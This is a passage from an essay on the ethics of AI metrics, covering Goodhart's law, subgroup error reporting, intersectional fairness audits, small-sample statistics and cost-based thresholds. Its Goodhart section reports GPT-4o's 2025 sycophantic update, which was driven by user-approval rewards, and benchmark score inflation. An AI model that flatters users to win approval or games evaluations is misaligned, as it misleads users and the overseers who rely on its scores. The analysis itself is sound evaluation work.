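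*Enter the metrics* (Krijger, 2021) separates two kinds of conflict within an organisation that a list of principles can't resolve. Principles can conflict with one another, as when a bank should collect little data to protect privacy but a lot of data to judge what a customer can afford. A single principle can also have rival technical versions, as fairness does. In both cases the organisation usually chooses according to what it already values, often efficiency or profit. Staff may not notice that they are choosing, because only one option looks sensible to them. A welfare office under pressure to save money might define success as fraud recovered per investigator, much as a police force might count investigative leads. Krijger concludes that companies need to examine how they make these decisions, as well as which principles they endorse.

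What researchers have chosen to measure is certainly uneven. Rismani and colleagues, whose collection of 791 measures appeared earlier, sorted them by principle and by the part of the AI system that each one assesses. Some measures fall under more than one heading:

| Principle | Share of measures | Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 46.4% | Model | 57.3% |
| Transparency | 21.1% | Output | 42.6% |
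| Privacy | 14.2% | Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Trust | 10.6% | Data or input | 16.2% |
| The other seven, including dignity and responsibility | about 10% | | |

The review found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users later experienced. This is a serious gap, since preventing harm is usually the reason for measuring. The gap doesn't prove that powerful people steered the research, because convenience would produce much the same pattern. Researchers can compute a fairness metric from a spreadsheet, but to study dignity they have to talk to people. The search only covered publications up to August 2023, so it missed most of the work on recent language models.

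Using numbers for convenience can still shift authority from one group to another. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) argues that when quantified work dominates AI ethics, people's lived experience stops counting as a legitimate part of it. The paper proposes "humble technical practices", or technical work that makes its own limits clear. For example, the welfare office could publish its false-flag rate with a statement that the rate leaves out what a suspended payment did to a family.

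*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) takes its main example from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. If two people are equally ill, but one received $8,000 of treatment last year and the other $5,000, an algorithm that predicts cost will tend to rank the second as healthier.

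Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They then simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit of how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the problem. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that such audits can lead to "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and it reaches the public with an auditor's approval. They propose that every important audit answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gets the benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, someone at the health system would have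 had to state that cost was a proxy for need and defend that choice. They think existing impact assessments could include these questions, so the test wouldn't require a new regulator.

Supporters of indicators can count the discovery of the health algorithm's fault as a success for their own methods. Researchers found it with a convergent validity test, which compared the algorithm's scores with a second measure, how ill the patients were. Validating a metric against outcomes is therefore a good answer to the charge that it hides its makers' assumptions, provided that someone does the validation and can get the data. The measure of illness would need checking too, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded illnesses.

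Validation is much less useful for deciding who should choose the aim. It can show whether a score tracks medical need, but not whether extra care should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most from it. Human sign-off doesn't settle this either if the person signing is responsible for the same budget that made cost look like a sensible target. The critics are right on this point, and the remedy has to be a rule about who decides. KPIs can track some parts of that rule, such as how long a patient waits for a person to review a refusal.

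### When people work towards the number

A fairly chosen and well-validated measure can still become unreliable later. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the same problem arises in other fields.

Suppose a welfare office has three districts and counts successful appeals as a sign of wrongful accusations. At first, 40% of wrongly flagged claimants in each district appeal and win, so the count is an excellent guide to how many people were wrongly accused. Head office then tells every district to cut successful appeals to 20 a year. The second and third districts could improve their systems, but it's quicker to make the appeal form longer so that fewer people appeal.

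| District | False flags | Successful appeals before the target | Successful appeals after the target | Share of wrongly flagged people who win an appeal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 80 | 20 | 10% |

Total appeals have fallen from 140 to 60, but there are still 350 false flags, and the KPI no longer distinguishes the best district from the worst. Before the target was set, appeals varied only with false flags, because nobody had a reason to change anything else that affected them. The target gave managers a reason, and the correlation between appeals and false flags disappeared.

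This can happen without any dishonest managers. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a weighted sum of two signals, accuracy checks and users' thumbs-up ratings. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.7 with users. If *w* is the weight on the users' ratings, the totals are

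honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.7*w* = 0.5 + 0.2*w*.

The flattering reply scores higher when *w* is above 0.6. A small change in the weight, from 0.55 to 0.65, therefore reverses which reply the training favours. The users' ratings then go up, so anyone who watches only those will think the model has improved.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment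 was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related issues. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Managers weighed this against the good results and released the model, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

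Training on users' approval fits Goodhart's law, but the lack of a sycophancy test was a separate failure, a simple omission that would have been dangerous even if nobody had optimised anything. The A/B test also relied on an average, which can hide serious harm to a small share of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million. A change that seriously harmed one in a thousand of them would harm 500,000 people, and the average rating might hardly move.

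Public benchmarks give companies a commercial reason to chase high scores, and Branford and Kraft collect several examples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test created by Epoch AI, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. Neither organization disclosed the funding until o3 came out, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The FrontierMath case shows a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to distrust a score but doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

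A score can mislead even when no one tries to cheat. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. If the correct response to a customer is to leave the booking alone, a grader who checks only the booking can't distinguish a careful agent from an idle one. Running a do-nothing agent first is an easy way to find such faults, and its score is a more accurate baseline than zero.

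There are several practical defences against Goodhart's law, and they work better than the replies to the other objections. For example, the welfare office can have an outside auditor investigate a random sample of flagged claims in each district, whether or not anyone appealed. The auditor's estimates would again be close to 50, 100 and 200, and a longer form wouldn't change them. But the problem returns if the managers' bonuses depend on the audit and they can influence which claims the auditor sees.

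An organisation can also retire a metric that people have learned to beat. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and published evidence that leading models had been trained on material from it. Retiring a metric breaks the record that let people compare one year with the next, though running the old and new measures together for a while helps. Organisations rarely plan for this, and the research gives them little guidance. Rismani and colleagues found no paper in their collection that discussed how its proposed measures could support long-term monitoring.

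Neither an audit nor a new benchmark would have caught GPT-4o's flattery if nobody had thought to test for it. The testers who came closest had an uneasy feeling but no number to support it. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases on qualitative evidence even when metrics such as A/B tests look good. That gives human reviewers a power they lacked in April 2025, since reviewers who can only advise will usually be overruled when the metrics are favourable. It also brings back some of the unstated judgement that KPIs were supposed to replace. A company can limit this by making reviewers write down why they blocked a release and by turning any recurring concern into a test.

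## The case for reporting by subgroup instead of on average

Comparing average ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can favour a change that seriously harms a few users if enough others like it slightly more. Advocates of disaggregation, which means reporting a metric separately for each subgroup, object to this on moral grounds. They also have the practical worry that an average can improve while one group, or even every group, does worse.

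### Why small gains may not add up

Suppose a new fraud system saves 100,000 claimants five minutes each but wrongly cuts off one family's payments for four months. The savings come to about 8,300 hours and the four months to about 2,900, so a manager who compared only total hours would approve the system.

One explanation of what is wrong with this sum comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so Scanlon compares complaints one at a time. The family can complain of four months without money, while each of the others can complain only of losing five minutes, and they can't pool their complaints. John Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism, by adding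 up everyone's welfare, ignores "the separateness of persons", since a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another who is harmed to provide it.

A strict ban on adding up gains and losses across people is hard to accept. Derek Parfit imagined a world where everyone will die at 30 unless someone helps. The helper can give one person, Blue, 40 extra years, or give five extra years each to Blue and a million others. Nobody else would lose as much as Blue, so the one-at-a-time rule favours giving her the 40 years, which Parfit thought was clearly wrong. *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (Hirose, 2013) also rejects the claim that adding up across people fails to take their separateness seriously. A weaker version of the rule can still be defended, in which numbers count when the harms are comparable but trivial gains don't cancel a grave harm. The welfare office can apply this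 version by setting a separate limit on suspended payments instead of offsetting them against time saved.

The argument so far is about individuals, and a subgroup's error rate is also an average. If the rate is 20%, four in five members of the group suffered no error. Groups still matter, because once the office knows that people with a certain trait face ten times the usual risk, it knows roughly who will suffer next year's errors, and it is choosing to impose that risk on them.

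Rawls's difference principle, used earlier in the loan example, compares classes of people directly. His main argument for it was reciprocity, meaning that under the principle the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off. A rival principle guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises the average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls conceded that this view was much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. He replied that people at the bottom would see others prosper at their expense, lose self-respect and withdraw from public life, and that citizens would never stop arguing about how high the minimum should be.

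Rawls was writing about a society's economic institutions, and his worst-off class is the one with the lowest income. The group with the highest error rate in a tax-fraud detection system might be rich people with complicated accounts. Applying his principle to error rates is therefore an analogy, and it works best when the group with the highest error rate is also badly off in other ways.

### When the average improves and people don't

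The practical argument for reporting by subgroup is that an average can improve while one group's results get worse. In an earlier example, 900 people faced an error rate of 2% and 100 faced 20%, for an average of 3.8%. If an update cuts the large group's rate to 1% and raises the small group's to 25%, the average falls to 3.4%, and a manager with a KPI for the average would report progress.

Even a rise in every group can disappear. Here are the false flags among 1,000 honest claimants in two successive years:

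| | Simple claims | Complicated claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
| This year | 27 of 900 (3%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |

The system got worse at both kinds of claim, but the overall rate fell by half. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it happened here because complicated claims went from half the total to a tenth. Perhaps self-employed people heard about the false accusations and stopped applying. To remove the effect, the office can apply this year's rates to last year's mix of claims, which gives an overall rate of 14%, up from 11%.

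The same arithmetic can make a subgroup report misleading. Suppose the system wrongly flags 2% of simple claims and 20% of complicated ones, whoever makes them. If 10% of citizens' claims and 50% of immigrants' claims are complicated, the error rates are 3.8% for citizens and 11% for immigrants. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally do better for some groups than others, because their data differ. It examines weighted evaluations that adjust for such differences. But Grazioso and colleagues point out that controlling for a stand-in for a protected trait may mask a disparity. If immigrants' claims are complicated because the office demands more documents from them, the adjustment hides that unfairness. The office should publish the error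 rates with and without the adjustment and say why the claims differ.

### Four ways to combine group scores

An organisation with separate scores for each group usually still has to choose one system. Suppose the scores below are the percentages of honest claimants whom three systems correctly leave alone, and the office requires at least 70 for every group:

| System | Group A | Group B | Group C | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Every group at 70 or above? |
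|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 | 96 | 60 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 60 | No |
| Y | 92 | 88 | 72 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 72 | Yes |
| Z | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78 | Yes |

System X has the highest arithmetic mean, Y the highest geometric mean and Z the highest minimum. The standard of 70 rules out X but not Y or Z, so the office needs a second rule to choose between them. If it then takes the system with the higher arithmetic mean, it picks Y.

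The names for these rules come from political philosophy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets out three of them as fairness criteria. Maximin picks the system with the highest minimum score, the sufficientarian rule depends on whether every group is above a threshold, and the prioritarian rule gives the worst-off group extra weight. In the table, if Group C's score counts *k* times as much as each of the others, X ranks first when *k* is below 1.25, Y between 1.25 and 3.5, and Z above 3.5. So people who agree that the worst-off deserve priority can still disagree about which system to buy.

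The minimum is the simplest worst-group metric, and the crudest. It can't distinguish scores of 99, 99 and 78 from scores of 78, 78 and 78. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) found that 83% of the entries in a 2021 search-engine competition were tied when judged by their worst result. The usual repair is leximin, which compares the worst scores, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. Leximin would still choose Z over Y, though, and so give up 12 points for Group A and nine for Group B to gain six for Group C. (Neither rule rewards levelling down, which means making the better-off groups worse without helping anyone.)

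A minimum standard is easier to write into a contract, and an office can still use the average alongside it. But a supplier gets no credit for raising Group C's score from 60 to 69, and has no reason to raise it beyond 70. Rawls's complaint about the size of the minimum also applies here. A threshold set at whatever the current system already achieves protects nobody, so an office can answer the complaint only by working out how a score of 70 affects people.

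### Trading one value for another

The same choice of formula arises when a composite score combines values instead of groups, because in a plain average a high score on one value can fully offset a low score on another. The best-known precedent for changing the formula is the Human Development Index (HDI), the United Nations Development Programme's yearly score for countries, which combines health, education and income.

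Until 2010 the HDI was an arithmetic mean of the three. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) illustrates the problem with sets of scores that all average 0.5:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

UNDP defines development as the freedom to live a long, healthy *and* creative life, so it switched to the geometric mean, which keeps a high score in one dimension from fully making up for a low score in another. The switch changed countries' rankings only moderately. The geometric mean falls sharply when any score is close to zero, so in 2011 UNDP lowered the bottom of its income scale from $163 to $100.

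The economist Martin Ravallion agreed that full compensation was a flaw but thought the switch to the geometric mean had worsened how the index valued longevity. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. It was about $9,000 per person a year in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. The switch had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Under a geometric mean, equal percentage changes cancel out, and Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that a few cents raised it by a large percentage. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion argued that a different generalisation of the old index would have limited compensation more transparently.

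An ethical score for AI would have the same problem. If a system scores 90 for privacy, 90 for reliability and 3 for fairness, raising fairness from 3 to 4 would let privacy fall to 67.5 without lowering the geometric mean. Few people would choose that trade. Anyone who publishes a composite should therefore either show how much a gain in one value can offset a loss in another, at the scores real systems get, or set a separate minimum for each value.

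Balancing the values also doesn't show how outcomes differ between people. Alkire and Foster, two economists who study poverty, note that two countries with the same average achievements get the same Human Development Index score, however unequally their citizens share those achievements. UNDP publishes an inequality-adjusted version alongside the main index. A company that reports a balanced score for privacy and fairness would still need the figures for each group.

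### Groups that single-attribute reports miss

A report by race and a report by gender can both look clean while the system fails people at the intersection. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, construct the extreme case. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 250 people in each of the four groups, the results are:

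| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every single-attribute figure is 50%, but the system rejects all Black women and all white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result, though it can happen without anyone intending it. They found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a 2019 follow-up found such violations common among systems that satisfied the single-attribute tests.

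Kearns and colleagues check a defined family of groups, such as all combinations of race, gender and disability, rather than every possible group, because any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Even ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. In the worst case no efficient method can search such families reliably, but in practice an auditor can train an ordinary model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model does clearly better than guessing, the people it predicts the system will accept are a group that the system favours.

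Their fairness rule multiplies each group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and limits the product. For Black women in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A group that makes up 1% of the population and is always rejected scores only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so it would pass a limit of 0.01. The rule weights groups by size because nobody can estimate rates for tiny groups reliably, but this makes small groups count for little, as they do in an average, which is the problem subgroup reporting was meant to correct. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the difficulty more generally. As groups shrink, metrics either combine meaningless estimates or use a weaker standard of fairness that can still be computed.

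Multicalibration offers a related guarantee for scores. A score is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan, about 30% repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, show how a lender could satisfy this for a whole community and still treat some of its members badly. Suppose 200 people in a poor district each have a 90% chance of repaying and 800 have a 40% chance. A lender that gives all 1,000 the average score of 50% is calibrated for the district, but if it lends only to people who score above 80%, none of the 200 strong applicants gets a loan.

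A multicalibrated score must be approximately calibrated for every sufficiently large group in a chosen family, including groups that overlap. If steady work and a clean rent record identify the 200 strong applicants, and the family includes that combination, their score must be close to 90%. The training method repeatedly searches for a group and a score level where the predictions are off by more than a set tolerance, and corrects them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the method can start from any existing predictor without making it less accurate overall, which is unusual for a fairness requirement.

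Multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups. In one example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain every day and city B a 20% chance. Over ten days it rains eight times in A and twice in B, matching the forecasts. But someone who predicts rain whenever the chance is above 50% would have wrongly predicted it on both of A's dry days and on none of B's eight. Multicalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as given. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a score that is multicalibrated for arrests will reproduce that pattern.

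### Small groups and chance findings

Every further breakdown leaves fewer people in each group. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and disability status make 120 combinations, so an audit of 3,000 claimants has an average of 25 people in each.

Suppose the office checks 60 honest claimants from a small group and finds no false flags. If the true rate of false flags were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the office can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 5%. In general, zero errors in *n* cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

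The shortage is worse for missed cases, because only true cases count towards the rate. If 5% of the 600 claimants in a group have committed fraud, there are 30 cases. If the system catches 24 of them, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%. In *KAISEN*, a study of audits of clinical risk models on synthetic data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) warn that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to show a disparity.

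Dramatic results need the same caution. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested how well a model predicted hospital deaths in 30 groups, each a combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The model predicted between 33% and 100% of deaths, depending on the group, and figures for ethnicity, gender or insurance alone concealed much of this variation. But one of the notable groups had only five deaths, so each death changed its figure by 20 percentage points. The study found the same effect in groups with more deaths, which is better evidence that the variation is real.

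Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 26 groups all get equal treatment and the office tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 74% chance that at least one will appear to have a problem, assuming the tests are independent. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups using four methods with a standard correction. Two methods still raised far too many false alarms, and another found only 47% of the real violations in one configuration.

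A KPI based on the worst group is especially sensitive to chance. If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 10%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 18% or more. If a manager gives that group extra attention, its rate will probably fall next year whether or not the attention helped, and another group will have the worst rate.

Some group will score lowest even when the groups are arbitrary. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) sorted the people in a face-recognition test by the first letter of their names. Accuracy fell from 90% for A to F to 83% for S to Z. Names may carry some information about background, but nobody would conclude from this gap that the software discriminates against people whose names come late in the alphabet. An auditor should have a reason to suspect that the software works worse for a group before treating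 that group's low score as a finding.

### Getting a usable figure from a small group

The easiest remedy is to report the number of cases and an uncertainty interval beside every rate. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, does this for each subgroup. For some metrics, it switches to a different method in groups of 50 or fewer, where a common formula is unreliable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) similarly matches the test to group size.

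*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) goes further and scores only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If the interval for a group's gap runs from 3 to 21 points, the group scores 3. If it runs from −5 to 35, the group scores zero. This keeps managers from reacting to random variation, but it would be a dangerous KPI on its own, because wider intervals lower the score, so an office could improve its result by auditing fewer people. The report should list any group whose interval is too wide to show whether there is a gap as "unresolved", with a date by which the office will have more data.

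Reports should show how badly each subgroup is affected separately from how certain that estimate is. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated a small, badly affected group and a large, barely affected one. A ranking that ignored statistical power always put the small group first, while one that accounted for power did so 94% of the time. The study also found its largest gap in a group with substantial uncertainty, and it suggests using shrinkage for very small groups.

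Shrinkage pulls a small group's figure towards the average of related groups. Suppose related groups have an error rate of 8%, and the office gives that average the weight of 60 cases. A group with four errors in 20 cases has a raw rate of 20% and a pooled estimate of 11%. With 40 errors in 200 cases, the raw rate is still 20% but the estimate is about 17%, because the group's own data count for more. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to share information between groups in a similar way.

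Pooling can also hide the harm that the auditor is looking for. A regression that adds separate effects for race and gender would estimate a 50% acceptance rate for all four groups in the gerrymandering table, since neither attribute has an effect alone. The model has to include effects for combinations of attributes, and the auditor should check the pooled estimates against the raw counts wherever those are large enough.

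Planning the sample in advance avoids much of the trouble. If a group makes up 2% of honest claimants, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 40 of its members. At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error for that group is about nine percentage points either way. Sampling 400 people from each of five groups requires the same number of investigations and narrows the margin to about three points for every group. The office then has to weight the groups by their true shares to get the overall rate. Choosing the groups beforehand also limits chance findings. If staff notice an unexpected gap in another group, they can treat it as tentative and test it on new cases.

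Reporting by subgroup requires the office to know who belongs to which group. Grazioso and colleagues note that sensitive attributes may be missing from the data, or present only as inferences or proxies. Leaving ethnicity out of a system makes unfairness harder to measure, and the system may still be unfair because other features can carry the same information. Guessing ethnicity from postcodes tends to make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 5% and 15%, and the guess is right for 80% of people in each. If wrong guesses are unrelated to the system's errors, the measured rates will be 7% and 13%.

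Asking people directly is better, and it costs much less than investigating them. The office could send a voluntary survey to many claimants, keep the answers from caseworkers, and investigate a sample from each group. People who decline to answer may differ from those who reply, though. Finding 400 members of a group that makes up 2% of claimants would take about 20,000 replies. For a group that makes up one in a thousand, it would take 400,000, and the office would learn more by reading that group's complaints one at a time.

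## Choosing metrics by what each error costs

A welfare office that reports its fraud-detection errors by subgroup knows how often its system wrongly flags people in each group and how often it misses fraud. The office may still not know what to change, because moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. One approach is to weigh each error by the harm it does, then look for the system and threshold that minimize total harm.

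### The rule for setting a threshold

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to read patients' messages. The system estimates the probability *p* that a patient needs to see a doctor that day, and flags the patient if *p* is above a threshold. A false positive wastes an appointment, while a false negative leaves a seriously ill patient at home. Call the costs of these errors C_FP and C_FN, measured in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

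The expected cost of a decision is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Flagging a patient is a mistake only if the patient is well, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed patient is nine times as bad as a wasted appointment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The bank's 80% cutoff in the earlier loan example follows from the same rule.

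Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule in general form and points out that the best action can be one that will probably prove unnecessary. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. At the clinic, about nine in ten patients who score just above 10% won't need the appointment. Doctors who see those patients may decide that the system is broken, even though the threshold is correct.

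Each cost in the formula is how much worse an error is than the right decision. This matters when a flag leads to a treatment with side effects, because patients who have the disease suffer the side effects too. If the treatment does half as much harm as the untreated disease, treating a sick patient reduces the total harm by only half. A miss is then as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is 50%. Treating a miss as twice as bad because the disease is twice as harmful as the treatment would give a threshold of 33%.

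Such a table of costs is easy to get wrong. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a popular machine-learning library, uses these costs. Elkan objects that these costs aren't measured from the same baseline. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the 1 can only be a missed profit, and a bank that counts missed profits as costs should also count the profits it makes.

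The mistake is less serious than it sounds when the bank is choosing a system. Its profit equals the number of good applicants minus the total cost, so on the same applicants the system with the lowest cost also makes the most money, and the best cutoff is a one-in-six chance of default whether the bank minimizes cost or maximizes profit. But the total cost can mislead as a KPI, because the number of good applicants can change from year to year. If a bank has 100 good applicants and a cost of 30 one year, then 200 good applicants and a cost of 50 the next, its profit rises from 70 to 150 while its KPI gets worse.

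### Getting the probabilities right

The rule also needs calibrated scores. Many systems rank people well but give scores that are too extreme. Elkan cites naive Bayes, a simple and common method, as an example. The clinic then has to either recalibrate the scores or try several thresholds on past messages and keep the one with the lowest cost.

Scores that are right in one place can be wrong in another. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them when the base rate changes but ill and healthy people each look the same as before. The formula is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by the new base odds and divided by the old base odds.

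If the fraud system from the first example moves from a district where 5% of claimants commit fraud to one where 20% do, the base odds of fraud rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. A score of 30% in the old district should therefore become 67% in the new one. An office that wanted to flag everyone above 10% would have to flag everyone with an old score above about 2.3%. If it kept the cutoff at 10% on the old scale, it would miss many cases that are worth investigating given its costs.

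Developers sometimes try to account for costs during training by removing some of the common cases, so that the rare ones have more influence. Elkan argues that this has little effect on the standard methods he examined, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost rule afterwards. Most software doesn't apply this rule automatically. scikit-learn uses a threshold of 50% unless the developer changes it, which is probably not the best choice, according to its own tutorial.

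### Two systems and 1,000 patients

Suppose the clinic can buy either of two systems and tests both on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need a same-day appointment. System A flags 60% of the patients who need one and 5% of the others. System B flags 90% of those who need one and 20% of the others.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 10 |
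| False alarms | 45 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Total cost if a miss counts as *r* false alarms | 45 + 40*r* | 180 + 10*r* |

System A is much more accurate. System B makes 135 more false alarms but misses 30 fewer patients, so it does less total harm whenever a miss is more than 4.5 times (135 / 30) as bad as a false alarm. Few doctors would hesitate to waste five appointments to reach one seriously ill patient. Yet system B is less accurate than flagging nobody, which would classify 900 of 1,000 patients correctly.

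System A might do better with a lower threshold. The two suppliers may even be selling the same software with different settings. The clinic should therefore ask each supplier for results at several thresholds before comparing the systems.

### Net benefit

Total cost has no natural zero, and a figure such as "280 false alarms' worth of harm" means little to most people. Net benefit converts it into cases found. It is the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of people examined:

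net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the threshold that fits the costs. The weight *t* / (1 − *t*) is just one divided by the cost ratio. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, *t* is 1/11, or 9.1%, and each false alarm cancels a tenth of a true positive.

At that ratio, system A has a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.045 / 10 = 0.0555, and system B has 0.090 − 0.180 / 10 = 0.072. System B is as good as a system that finds 72 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms, and system A is as good as one that finds 55.5. The difference of 16.5 patients equals the difference in total cost (445 − 280 = 165 false alarms), at 10 false alarms per patient.

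Vickers and Elkin, two medical researchers, built a method called decision curve analysis on this measure in 2006. The analyst calculates net benefit at many thresholds and plots the results as a curve, next to the curves for flagging everyone and flagging no one. A system is useful only where it beats both. Here are the figures for the two systems, per 1,000 patients, with their settings held fixed:

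| Cost ratio | Matching threshold | Flag no one | System A | System B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 15 | −90 | −800 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 45 | 30 | −200 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 55.5 | 72 | 10 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0 | 58.5 | 84 | 70 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0 | 59.6 | 88.2 | 91 |

System A is the best of the four options when a miss is worth between 0.75 and 4.5 false alarms, and system B is the best between 4.5 and 72. Above 72, the clinic should see every patient who writes in and save the price of the software. (A full decision curve would also reset each system's threshold at every ratio, which would usually improve the results.)

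### The costs inside common metrics

Accuracy, as an earlier example showed, treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and other metrics imply cost ratios of their own. To make such ratios explicit, Flores and colleagues define a system's regret as its average cost per case compared with perfect decisions. They scale the costs so that a false positive costs *c* and a false negative costs 1 − *c*. When *c* is one half, every mistake costs one half, so regret is half the error rate and

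accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret.

Picking the most accurate system is therefore the same as minimising regret at a cost ratio of one. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction and a missed cancer can kill, it amounts to treating the side effect as half as bad as death.

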